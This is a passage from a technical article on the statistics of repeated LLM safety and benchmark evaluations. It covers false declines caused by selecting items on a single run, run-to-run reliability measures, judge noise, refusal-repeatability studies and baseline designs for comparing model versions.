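The false decline is then (1 − 0.81)(1 − 0.61), or 7.4 percent. Dividing half the flip rate by the pass rate, 0.06/0.81, gives the same result without needing ρ. Of the 164 items that passed run 1, 8.5 percent failed run 2. Of the 160 that passed run 2, 6.3 percent had failed run 1. The two runs are interchangeable when nothing has changed, so it makes sense to use both.

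The same shortcut works for more than two runs. An item the model passes in x of K runs contributes x(K − x)/[K(K − 1)], so 7 passes in 10 runs contribute 21/90, or 0.23. Dividing the average contribution across all items by the pass rate gives the false decline.

| Measure | Question it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | How often does a result change between two runs? | 12% |
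| φ | Do the same items tend to pass both times? | 0.61 |
| Cohen's kappa | How much do the runs agree beyond chance? | 0.61 |
| Intraclass correlation | How much of the variance comes from lasting differences between items? | 0.61 |
| Split-half reliability | How repeatable is an item's average over several runs? | Needs more than two runs |

φ, κ and the ICC agree here because both runs have nearly the same pass rate. If the pass rates differ, κ falls below φ, because φ ignores a general shift between the runs and κ doesn't. Versions of the ICC can differ for the same reason. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both a "consistency" version, which ignores such a shift, and an "absolute agreement" version, which counts it as error. If the consistency version is clearly larger, there is a systematic difference between the measurements.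 In a test–retest study, that would suggest that something changed between the runs after all.

Published flip rates need particular care because researchers define them differently. Yagubyan counts the share of runs that disagree with the most common result. Larsen counts the share of items whose result changes at least once across all runs, and that share grows with the number of runs. For an item that passes 90 percent of the time, 10 percent of runs would disagree with the most common result, and two given runs would differ 18 percent of the time. The item's result would change at least once in 41 percent of sets of five runs and 88 percent of sets of 20.

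### One run and the average of ten

An average over several runs is more repeatable than a single run, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. With K runs per item, the error variance shrinks to 1/K of its former size and the variance between items stays the same. Substituting this into the ICC gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

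reliability of a K-run average = Kρ / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

*Beyond the Mean*, the study of successive Llama and Qwen versions, ran each model ten times on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.7. For Llama 3, it reports an ICC of 0.780 for one run and a reliability of 0.973 for the ten-run average. The second figure follows from the first by the formula: 10 × 0.780 / (1 + 9 × 0.780) = 0.973.

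The study used the split-half method to get the higher figure. For each item, it randomly divided the ten runs into two groups of five and calculated the pass rate in each. The correlation between these pass rates across items is the reliability of a five-run average, and the Spearman–Brown formula with K = 2 converts it to the reliability of a ten-run average. With ρ = 0.780, we'd expect a correlation of about 0.947 between the halves, which the formula converts to 0.973. The study repeated this for 1,000 random splits and took the median so that the result didn't depend on a single split.

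The formula for the false decline needs the reliability of one run, because one run selected the items. For Llama 3, with μ = 0.370, it gives

(1 − 0.370)(1 − 0.780) = 0.139

or about 14 points. Putting in 0.973 by mistake would give 1.7 points, about an eighth of the right answer. The last column below gives the false decline for all four models, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | μ | ρ (one run) | Reliability of ten-run average | False decline |
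|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 37.0% | 0.780 | 0.973 | 13.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 38.6% | 0.735 | 0.966 | 16.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 44.9% | 0.894 | 0.988 | 5.8 points |
| Qwen 3 | 47.7% | 0.958 | 0.996 | 2.2 points |

The reliability of all four ten-run averages looks excellent, yet the false declines range from 2 to 16 points. If a paper reports only R, the reliability of a K-run average, we can recover the single-run reliability ρ as R/[K − (K − 1)R]. The result is sensitive to rounding in R when R is close to 1. For Qwen 3, the formula gives 0.961 instead of 0.958.

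Averaging ten more runs after the selection wouldn't shrink Llama 3's 14 points, because a single run would still have selected the items.

### Why the mix of items matters

Reliability depends on how much the items differ as well as on how noisy each one is. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* shows with simulated data that, for the same measurement error, more spread between subjects gives higher test–retest reliability. The paradox is that some of psychology's most dependable effects make poor measures of individuals. In the Stroop task, people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink if the word names a different colour. *The reliability paradox* cites a project that reproduced this effect in every attempt. But if nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount, the task can't reliably rank people by how much they slow down.

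The same thing can happen with test items. These three invented sets all contain 1,000 items that pass 96 percent of the time:

| Items | μ | ρ | False decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with p = 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 | 4% |
| 1,000 with p = 0.96 and 1,000 that never pass | 0.48 | 0.92 | 4% |
| 1,000 with p = 0.96 and 1,000 that always pass | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2% |

Adding items that never pass raises ρ from 0 to 0.92, but the false decline stays the same because those items never enter the selected set. Adding items that always pass halves the false decline and leaves ρ close to zero. The tester therefore can't infer the size of the false decline from ρ alone, and conventional labels, such as the rule Yagubyan cites that an ICC below 0.60 is "poor to moderate", are of little help. The tester should measure μ and ρ on the items in the comparison and use them together, because a value of ρ from MMLU-Pro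 is very weak evidence about a set of harmful requests.

### Larsen's study of refusals

Larsen's study is one of the few large tests of how repeatable refusals are. It used 876 requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from a similar collection called HarmBench. Each request was run 20 times on each of the four models, once for every combination of five random seeds and four temperatures, which gave 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once.

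| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Larsen emphasizes the last column. Its figures are higher than the others partly because 20 runs give a request more chances to change label than five do, and because it mixes four temperatures. Most safety tests use one temperature, so the column for that temperature is more relevant to them. Qwen 3 refused most often, in 92.5 percent of runs, but it also had the most requests that changed label over the 20 runs.

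Even the figures for one temperature overstate how often two single runs would differ, because they count every request whose label changed at least once in five runs. For such a request, only four to eight of the ten possible pairs of runs disagree. For Llama at temperature 1, Larsen reports that 23.6 percent of requests changed label at least once, and that an average of 92.6 percent of a request's runs got its most common label. Together these figures imply that two runs would give different labels to about 12 to 13 percent of requests, roughly half the published 23.6 percent.

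For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also measured how often a single run agrees with the majority of runs. Agreement was 98.7 percent at temperature 0, 95.1 at 0.3, 92.8 at 0.7 and 90.3 at 1.0, or 92.5 percent when all 20 runs were pooled. These figures are too favourable because the majority includes the run being checked. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time at random. A single run would agree with the majority of a set of five that includes it 69 percent of the time, but with the majority of five other runs only 50 percent of the time. Agreement also necessarily reaches 100 percent when the sample includes every run. Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at 0.3, all five at higher temperatures and ten when pooling. These numbers are therefore probably too low to reach the intended 97 percent agreement.

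Agreement with the majority can also be the wrong goal for safety. If a model refuses a request 60 percent of the time, the majority label is a refusal, but four in ten users who send it would get some kind of answer.

The agreement figures come from a different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, so they can't be combined with the flip rates in the table. With that judge, 32 percent of requests to Llama 3.1 8B changed label over the 20 runs, compared with 27.3 percent with Claude. The two judges agreed on 89.1 percent of the 35,005 replies that both labeled. But because both labeled most replies as refusals, they would have agreed on about 71 percent by chance, and κ was only 0.62.

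The Llama judge labeled 2,520 replies as refusals that Claude labeled as partial or full answers, while the reverse happened only 203 times. When Larsen kept only replies on which the judges agreed, the pooled flip rate fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. Larsen warns against attributing the whole drop to judge noise, because the filter may also remove borderline replies that really do vary.

The unstable copyright requests show why the mix of items matters. There were 112 of them, and the model gave a full answer in 45.9 percent of runs. By comparison, 22 percent of 118 hacking requests and 20 percent of 30 misinformation requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreed. Larsen assigned these subjects afterwards by keyword search, so the boundaries are rough. Still, a tester who leaves out copyright requests would probably find a smaller false decline in the same model.

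Larsen notes that larger models may behave differently. The method would work for them too, but the percentages may not carry over.

### Random and systematic errors by the judge

If a judge sometimes labels the same text differently, an item can flip even though the model's output hasn't changed. Suppose the judge reverses 3 percent of labels at random. An item with pass probability p now passes with probability 0.03 + 0.94p, which reduces the variance between items. For the set with μ = 0.90 and ρ = 0.6, the measured average becomes 0.876 and ρ falls to 0.44. The judge's errors alone raise the false decline from 4.0 to 7.0 percent.

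Larsen isolated the judge's noise by looking at requests for which a model gave exactly the same text with all five seeds. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B did so for 643 requests and Qwen 2.5 for 154. Any change of label on those requests must have come from the judge, Claude, which gave mixed labels to 1 of the 643 sets of Llama replies and 9 of the 154 sets from Qwen. A judge that is consistent on one model's replies may therefore be less consistent on another's. Claude ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to the noise.

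As a stress test of judge noise, Yagubyan chose pairs of replies that were similar in quality and so harder to compare. Two OpenAI models compared the same pairs 50 times on each of 29 tasks, and an average of 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Verdicts on the typical task were much more stable, with a median of 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other. Running the judges at temperature 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

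Random errors may barely affect a total, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. In Bin Safi's study, the labels from three calls to the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, differed on 12.1 percent of 900 replies, but the share labeled as harmful compliance varied by only 0.4 percentage points between the three passes. Someone who looked only at those totals might conclude that the judge is reliable enough. But the errors no longer cancel when a tester selects the items that passed and then counts failures, because that count includes errors in only one direction.

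Systematic errors are harder to detect by repetition because a judge that makes the same mistake every time gives the same label, which adds no noise to ρ. Bin Safi had Llama 3.1 8B label 900 replies from Gemma 3 12B with greedy decoding. Llama labeled none of them as compliance, while the reference judge found 128 cases. The two judges agreed on 78 percent of replies, mostly because refusals were so common. Bin Safi also sampled three labels per reply from Llama and two other small judges, and no judge's compliance count moved by more than three replies.

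A test–retest study with such a judge could measure a false decline near zero even when the model complies with many harmful requests. To find this error, the tester has to compare the judge with people or with other judges. Bin Safi also recommends publishing how often the judge used each label, which costs nothing and makes it easy to notice a judge that never uses "comply".

### Repeating the same harmful request

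Some researchers repeat prompts for a different reason, to estimate how often a model would fail in heavy use. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrowed the idea from engineers who expose electronic parts to heat or vibration to reveal faults sooner. Broadwater used 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark based on laws and company policies, with five for each of 18 kinds of risk. Each model received each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, and fewer times at higher temperatures.

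At temperature 0, Gemma 3N E4B failed in 19.5 percent of runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 7.8 percent, which scales to about 19,500 and 7,800 failures per 100,000 queries. These would be realistic forecasts only if users sent requests like the 90 in the test, and most users don't. The rates also depend on what counts as a failure, because most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish. If only harmful replies count, Gemma's rate is 5.4 percent and GPT-OSS's is 1.3 percent. If replies that don't clearly refuse also count, but harmless gibberish doesn't, the rates are 19.5 and 1.7 percent. Gemma's failure rate is therefore between 2.5 and 11 times GPT-OSS's, depending on the definition.

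Broadwater argues that testing each prompt only a few times hides such differences, because the two models scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 when tested three times per prompt. But more runs make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. Under the same scoring rules, the labels from the 100 runs would give about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Chance could hardly produce such large gaps between the three-run and 100-run scores, so something besides the number of runs must have differed between the two tests.

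Broadwater also found that fewer prompts had passed every run after 100 runs than after three. This is expected, because each extra run is another chance to fail.

The choice of prompts again made a large difference. On a separate calibration set, Gemma failed in only 5.5 percent of runs at temperature 0, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1.0. Higher temperatures don't always make failures more common. On the main set, GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8 percent at temperature 0 to about 3 percent at 0.8.

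Broadwater found that estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. The analysis treats runs as independent, but Broadwater cautions that shared server conditions could make the results look more certain than they are.

A failure rate alone isn't enough to calculate the false decline, which for Gemma could be anywhere from 0 to 19.5 percent, depending on ρ. To estimate ρ, a tester needs the number of failures for each prompt.

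## Choosing the items and the baseline runs

A tester first has to decide which items the result should describe. It can cover the whole set, including requests that the old model already answered, or only the items that the old model can pass, since only those have safe behaviour to lose. This choice can change the conclusion about an update. In the earlier example with a 5.2-point apparent decline, the selected items really lost 1.2 points, but the average pass rate over all 1,000 items did not change.

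A single run doesn't cleanly separate the items a model can pass from those it can't. Each item enters the selected set with probability p, so the real fall on that set is an average in which every item counts in proportion to its p:

real fall on the selected items = E[p(p − p′)] / μ

A request that the old model refuses only 40 percent of the time still affects this figure. A tester who wants to report only on requests that the old model refuses at least 95 percent of the time must first estimate p for each one, which takes many more runs.

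### Counting only the correct answers

The choice of items matters even when luck has almost no effect. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* measured this using arithmetic problems with linked steps. A model solved each problem as written and, separately, with one intermediate value changed, and the researchers checked whether its answer changed as it should. Researchers use such edits to judge whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer, and some analyses count only problems the model first solved correctly.

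GLM-5.3 gave these results on 1,000 problems:

| | Followed the change | Did not follow it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| Total | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

Over all the problems, GLM-5.3 followed the change 50.7 percent of the time. Among the 515 that it had solved, the figure was 58.1 percent, or 7.4 points higher. The study derives an exact formula for the gap. If A is 1 when the model follows the change and C is 1 when its original answer is correct, then

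gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1) = (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515 = 0.074

Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the confidence intervals for the two smallest include zero.

GLM-5.3 did better on short problems in both respects, which partly explains its gap. Differences between problems with different numbers of steps account for 42.8 percent of the gap, and the rest is unexplained. The study presents this as a description, not a cause, and the number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty. GLM-5.3 followed the change more often on problems with 11 steps than on those with three to eight.

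All these runs used greedy decoding, so repeating them would mostly have produced the same answers and the same gap. The 515 problems are a different population from the 1,000, and more runs wouldn't change that.

The same formula describes a safety retest. Let C be a pass on the first run and A a pass on the second, with nothing changed in between. The covariance is then ρμ(1 − μ), and the selected items' true pass rate exceeds that of the whole set by a gap of ρ(1 − μ). Adding the false decline, (1 − μ)(1 − ρ), gives 1 − μ. With μ = 0.90 and ρ = 0.6, the selected items pass 100 percent of the time in the first run and 96 percent in the second, while the whole set passes 90 percent of the time. Better measurement removes the false decline of 4 points but not the gap of 6 points. As items become more repeatable, the false decline shrinks and the choice of population matters more.

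The study also reviewed 18 papers and found that the population of answers can change between analyses in the same paper. One paper used only correct answers for one benchmark and a balanced mix of correct and incorrect answers for another. Other papers filtered on something other than correctness, such as whether the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. The 18 papers were not a systematic sample, so they don't show how common each practice is. The study recommends using every answer whenever the researcher can score them all, which is nearly always possible when testing refusals.

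### When training changes the denominator

The population can also change between the two measurements. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a model to write in a different style and then gave it safety training. Han tested it on 8,139 questions from KoBBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes in Korea. The questions don't give enough information to answer them, so the correct reply is "unknown".

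| | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers | 1,397 | 535 |
| Answers against the stereotype | 223 | 40 |
| Stereotyped share of these answers | 86.2% | 93.0% |
| Stereotyped share of all scored questions | 17.2% | 6.7% |

After safety training, the number of stereotyped answers fell by 62 percent, but answers against the stereotype fell by 82 percent, so the share of stereotyped answers rose. Someone who saw only that share would think the training had made the model more prejudiced. Of the 535 stereotyped answers that remained, 517 were on questions where the model had already given a stereotyped answer before the training.

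Han points out that the training determined which questions were in the denominator. Of the questions that at least one version answered, only about a third were answered by both. Han used temperature 0, and extra runs would not have helped here either. The remedy is a denominator that the training can't change. For example, a safety tester could report harmful answers as a share of all requests rather than only those the model answered.

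Sycophancy tests can have the same problem. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model gives up a correct first answer when the user objects without evidence, and how often it corrects a wrong first answer when given a reference note. Which rate a question counts towards depends on whether the model's first answer was correct. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained to resist pressure, the rate at which it gave up correct answers fell by 41.9 points on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure topics. But its first-answer accuracy also rose by 7.8 points, so at least 7.8 percent of all the questions newly counted towards that rate. This is probably too few to explain such a large fall, though it could matter for a smaller one. Measuring changes from right to wrong as a share of all questions would keep the denominator fixed.

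### Four designs compared

Once the tester has chosen the population, the remaining problem is luck in the first run. An apparent decline combines the false decline caused by chance, the effect of uneven change across items, and the change in the average pass rate. The table shows which of these remain in the result under each design. The designs after the first row are in order of preference. The run counts are for 1,000 items with μ = 0.90, ρ = 0.6, and one run of the new model per item.

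| Design | False decline | Uneven change | Change in the average | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on one run and retest | Stays | Stays | Stays | 1,900 |
| Run every item again | Removed | Removed | Stays | 2,000 |
| Fresh baseline for selected items | Removed | Stays | Stays | 2,800 |
| Split existing runs | Removed | Stays | Stays | 900, plus those that exist |
| Require five passes | Reduced | Stays | Stays | About 5,250 |

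**Running every item again** is the simplest design and should usually be the default. The original run already covers every item, so it can serve as the baseline without any correction. The tester only has to add the 100 items that failed in the original run, which makes the filtered test about 5 percent larger. In the example with uneven change, the tester would see about 47 flips in each direction and no change in the average.

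An average can hide serious losses, so the tester should publish the number of flips in each direction, not just the difference. A filter saves more runs when the old model passes few items. With μ = 0.30, the filtered test takes 1,300 runs and the full test takes 2,000. The saving could be decisive if the second measurement takes a lot of work, for example if a person spends an hour trying to get around each refusal.

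### Fresh runs for the selected items

If the tester does want a result for the selected items, they should run the old model on them again. In the example, it would pass about 864 of the 900 the second time, and the new model would pass about 853. The fair comparison is between 864 and 853, a fall of 1.2 points. Comparing 853 with the original 900 gives a misleading fall of 5.2 points.

The fresh baseline removes only the noise. The 1.2 points come from uneven change across items, and even a hundred fresh runs would not remove them, so supporting a claim about overall safety still requires testing the items that the filter excluded.

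Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, built such a re-measurement into an automated search for better harnesses. A harness is the set of instructions, tools and code around a model. In each round, an AI model proposed two changes, and the researchers scored each one by running 48 travel-planning tasks four times. They kept the better acceptable change and then measured the resulting harness again. These are three rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model:

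| Round | Score when chosen | Fresh score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.316 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.327 | 0.288 |
| 11 | 0.323 | 0.305 |

The first scores were too high by 0.030 on average, but the researchers picked these rounds to illustrate the problem. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the three chosen harnesses scored 0.380, 0.379 and 0.374 when chosen and 0.377, 0.366 and 0.390 afterwards, so the average didn't change. We would expect little inflation, because the typical noise in a four-run score was about 0.012, and choosing the better of two equally good candidates would inflate the score by only about 0.006 on average. The large drops in the table probably include some bad luck in the second measurement.

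An earlier search by the same team had a problem similar to that of a filtered safety test. One evaluation that scored high by luck became the baseline, and the search then rejected eight candidates in a row because they scored lower. Such a baseline makes harmless changes look like regressions, so the team now takes a fresh one after every accepted change.

Tian and colleagues also found that the same setup's score could differ by up to 0.05 between nights, more than many of the improvements they were looking for. The fresh baseline and the new model should therefore run in the same session if possible.

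One fresh run may not be enough, because a fault can affect a whole run. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang and colleagues report the difference between the best and worst of 50 single runs on the 1,319 arithmetic problems in GSM8K. For Qwen 2.5 7B it was 2.3 points, about what independent chance variation would produce given their standard errors. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 18.6 points, compared with about 3 expected from chance. Something other than independent luck on each problem must have affected at least one of those runs. A tester with a single baseline run couldn't notice such a fault.

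### Splitting runs that already exist

If a tester already has several runs of the old model on every item, some runs can select the items and the others can supply the baseline, without any new runs. With ten runs, for example, the tester could select items on the odd-numbered runs and measure their pass rate on the even-numbered ones. Alternating is better than selecting on the first five and measuring on the last five, because the server may have changed gradually. The tester should fix the selection rule before looking at the runs used for measurement.

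It is wasteful to use each run for only one purpose, so the tester can let every run take a turn as the selector. Suppose an item passed 7 of 10 runs. It would be selected seven times, and each time the other nine runs would contain six passes. Its baseline is therefore 6/9, or 67 percent, and not 7/10. If x is an item's number of passes in K runs, the baseline over all items is

baseline pass rate = Σ x(x − 1) / [(K − 1) Σ x]

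For the earlier table of 200 items with two runs each, this gives 300/324, or 92.6 percent, which matches the false decline of 7.4 percent. If the new model passes the same item x′ times in K′ runs, its pass rate on the same selected items is

new pass rate = Σ x(x′/K′) / Σ x

The difference between the two rates estimates the real fall on the selected items, with no false decline in it.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, use repeated splitting for a related problem. Teams often try many prompts on a benchmark and report the score of the best one. That score is probably too high because the winning prompt tends to be lucky as well as good (the winner's curse). The paper's method, SIREN, freezes the shortlist of prompts after the search has ended, then randomly splits questions that the search did not use into two halves. Scores on the first half determine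 how much weight each prompt gets, and the second half measures how well the weighted prompts perform. SIREN averages the results over ten random splits. It then estimates the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions, without repeating the search.

The researchers tested 11 models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, using two prompt-search methods. Choosing the best prompt and reporting its score on the same questions gave scores 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points.

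This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting rule. That rule gives a prompt only about 10 percent more weight than one scoring ten points lower, so the reference is close to the average score of the shortlist. The winner may really be better than that average. The paper acknowledges that the errors of the other methods can include this difference between rules.

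Another method in the same experiment gives a fairer estimate of the winner's curse. It also splits the questions in half ten times, but simply picks the best prompt on one half and scores it on the other. Its scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than those from choosing and scoring on the same questions. Even this gap may slightly overstate the inflation, because picking the best prompt is less reliable with only half the questions.

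A safety tester can't copy this method directly, because SIREN splits the questions. Each of the 900 items was selected because the model passed it on the first run, so splitting them into two groups of 450 would leave a false decline of 4 percent in both groups. A tester who selects items has to split the runs instead.

### Requiring several passes

A stricter filter reduces the false decline without a separate baseline. In the example, requiring five passes per item would cut the false decline from 4.0 to 1.2 percent if p follows a beta distribution. Even if the tester drops each item as soon as it fails, filtering takes about 4,430 runs of the old model, and testing the new model then takes about 815 runs.

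It makes more sense to require four passes and use the fifth run as the baseline, whatever its result. This takes the same number of runs of the old model and removes the whole false decline for any distribution of p.

A strict filter also changes the mix of items tested. An item that the old model passes with probability p has a p to the power K chance of passing all K required runs, so borderline items have little influence. A request that the old model refuses 70 percent of the time has only a 17 percent chance of passing five runs in a row. If the update cuts its refusal rate to 20 percent, the test will probably miss the drop. A strict filter is acceptable for checking whether dependable refusals have stayed dependable, but it is a poor choice for finding out how much harm an update could do, because borderline refusals may be the first to fail.

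### Test sets built from earlier failures

Developers sometimes collect requests that an old model handled badly and use them to test its successor. These sets are useful for checking whether a known problem remains, but they produce the false improvement described earlier.

Suppose a team keeps only the 100 items that the old model failed in the example. The old model's score on them is zero by construction, but it would pass about 36 if it were run again. The new model, which is no better on average, would pass about 47. Rerunning the old model for a fresh baseline therefore reduces the apparent improvement from 47 points to 11. The remaining 11 points are real on these items, but they reflect uneven change, not general progress. On the 900 items that the old model first passed, the same update looks like a loss of 1.2 points, which is also correct for those items.

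Ranking models on such a set also puts the old model at a disadvantage, because the set consists of its own failures. Its close relatives share some of that disadvantage, since they tend to fail on the same items. An unrelated model of the same overall quality would do better. A team can reduce the problem by reporting results on a second set that it chose without looking at any model's answers.

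If the team collects failures from ordinary use, and keeps a request after one bad reply even though users send it thousands of times, the set may contain many requests that the old model handled well nearly every time. Rerunning the old model on the set to get a fresh baseline would show this.

### More items or more repeats

With a fixed budget, the tester has to choose between testing more items and running each item more often. Zhang and colleagues, again in *Beyond the Singular*, give the variance of an average pass rate measured with n items and K runs each:

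variance = [μ(1 − μ) − Var(p)] / (nK) + Var(p) / n

The first term is noise within items and depends only on the total number of runs. The second comes from differences between items, and only more items can reduce it. So if the items are sampled from a larger population of requests, one run on each of many items gives the most precise average.

To compare two models on the same items, we replace Var(p) with the variance of the change, Var(p − p′), and add the noise of both models. The table uses the example with uneven change, where Var(p) is 0.054, Var(p − p′) is 0.0216 and each model's noise is 0.036 per run. The budget is 2,000 runs per model.

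| Items | Runs per item | Standard error of one model's average | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.67 points | 0.68 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.85 points | 0.76 points |
| 400 | 5 | 1.24 points | 0.95 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1.70 points | 1.20 points |

Using more items improves precision more than using more runs in both columns, but the advantage is smaller for the change, because many differences between items cancel out when both models are tested on the same ones. Going from one run to two makes the estimate of the change only 0.08 points less precise, and it lets the tester estimate ρ. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by AI judges, used three runs because a single run can't separate run-to-run noise from lasting differences. It also warns that only more judges, not more items, can reduce the error from a judge that favours one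 system over another.

Repeats become more valuable once the tester has used every available item. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) planned a budget for questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Differences between questions caused about 80 percent of the variance, so the plan was to add questions first, then different wordings of the prompt once the questions ran out. A plan with one run and one wording stopped improving at that point. If the tester cares only about the 1,000 items in the set, differences between items no longer add uncertainty, and two runs per model give a standard error of 0.60 points for the change.

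Some estimates benefit from repeats even when more items are available. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) analyses a measure in which part of the noise on each item shrinks with the square of the number of repeats. The best plan can then be somewhere between one run on many items and many runs on a few. Estimates of ρ also have this kind of noise because they depend on pairs of runs.

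The number of items can be misleading if many of them are near copies. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which generates arithmetic problems by changing the details in templates. With only 20 templates, going from 5 to 10 problems per template would reduce the standard deviation of the score by only about 2 percent. A set with fifty versions of the same request for malware would have a similar weakness. The paper recommends planning from earlier results on the same benchmark where possible. A pilot study for one evaluation would have taken 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation itself, so a pilot is worthwhile only if the team reuses what it learns.

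A more ambitious plan gives extra runs to the items whose results vary most. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes running every item a few times, estimating the standard deviation of each item's results, and dividing the remaining runs in proportion to those estimates (Neyman allocation). An item with p = 0.5 would ideally get about 2.3 times as many runs as one with p = 0.95.

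A few pass-or-fail runs give a poor estimate of how much an item's results vary. An item with a 0.95 probability of passing each run has an 86 percent chance of passing three pilot runs in a row, which would make its estimated standard deviation zero. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites work showing that allocating runs based on a small pilot can be less efficient than repeating every item the same number of times.

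It can also bring back the error the tester was trying to avoid. Suppose each item gets three runs, and only items with mixed results get seven more. If the tester then averages all the runs of each item, items with p = 0.95 will appear to fail about 2 percent of the time instead of the true 5 percent. The extra runs help correct for unlucky failures in the pilot, but an item that passes all three pilot runs gets no more runs and keeps its perfect score. To avoid this, the tester can use the pilot only to allocate runs and calculate the results only from later runs, with at least one later run for every item.

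### Sharing random seeds between models

The tester can also save runs by using the same random numbers to choose each token for both models, as Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) do in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. Their software adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total, so two models with similar probabilities will usually pick the same token.

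Suppose a reply can only be "yes" or "no", and the old model passes an item 80 percent of the time and the new one 70 percent. With separate random numbers, the old model passes and the new one fails in 24 percent of pairs, and the reverse happens in 14 percent. With shared numbers, the figures are 10 percent and zero. The average difference is 10 points either way, but the variance of the difference falls from 0.37 to 0.09, so the tester needs about a quarter as many runs.

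In general, the variance with separate random numbers equals the variance with shared ones plus twice the covariance between the two models' scores under sharing. The gain from sharing therefore depends on how similarly the models behave. In a comparison of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions, sharing gave the same precision with 40 percent fewer samples. The saving reached 75 percent for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones. Sharing might work well for an ordinary update, since the two versions often have much in common.

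Sharing random numbers between models changes any result that depends on which outputs form a pair. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between models' answers to 500 questions. Llama 3.1 8B and a compressed version of it tied for first place when the models used separate random numbers, but the original came first alone when they shared them. Flip counts also depend on the pairing, so a tester shouldn't compare a flip rate from runs that share random numbers with one from runs that don't. The formula for the false decline doesn't apply to runs that share random numbers either, because it assumes independent runs.

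Shared seeds can also hide unreliable behaviour. If the new model reuses the seed from the run that selected the items, many lucky passes will repeat, and an unchanged model would show no decline. Users don't share the tester's seed, so they would still see the failures. It is better to use new seeds after selection, with each seed used for both the old model's fresh baseline and the new model's run. Several seeds are needed because one seed shows only one possible reply from each model.

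The method assumes that both models divide text into the same tokens. It works less well on long replies, because once the two replies differ by a token, the same random numbers apply to different text. It also requires control over how the software draws tokens, which a model's developer has but most of its customers don't.

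## Adding a control in which the tested factor is absent

If only the model changes between two measurements, a fresh run of the old model is a fair baseline. But if the tester edits the prompt or adds a user's objection, rerunning the original prompt can be too weak a control, because almost any edit changes some answers. With only that comparison, the tester may blame the content of the edit for changes that an unrelated edit would also have caused.

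In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) selected 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where the patient's gender had no bearing on the answer. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9 percent of them when the gender was swapped. It changed 14.1 percent of its answers when the researchers instead reworded one sentence of each question without changing the gender, and chance could easily explain the difference. Without this control, the first result would look like gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the rewording, which suggests a small gender effect.

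The rewording served as an unchanged control, meaning a second measurement of the same items without the factor being tested. The control should otherwise match the test condition as closely as possible, including side effects such as a longer prompt.

### Four kinds of control

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The same prompt, run again | Does the edit change more results than chance does? |
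| A harmless paraphrase that changes as much text | Does it change more than rewording does? |
| An irrelevant extra sentence | Does it change more than any added text does? |
| The same conversation without the objection | Does the objection change more than simply asking again? |

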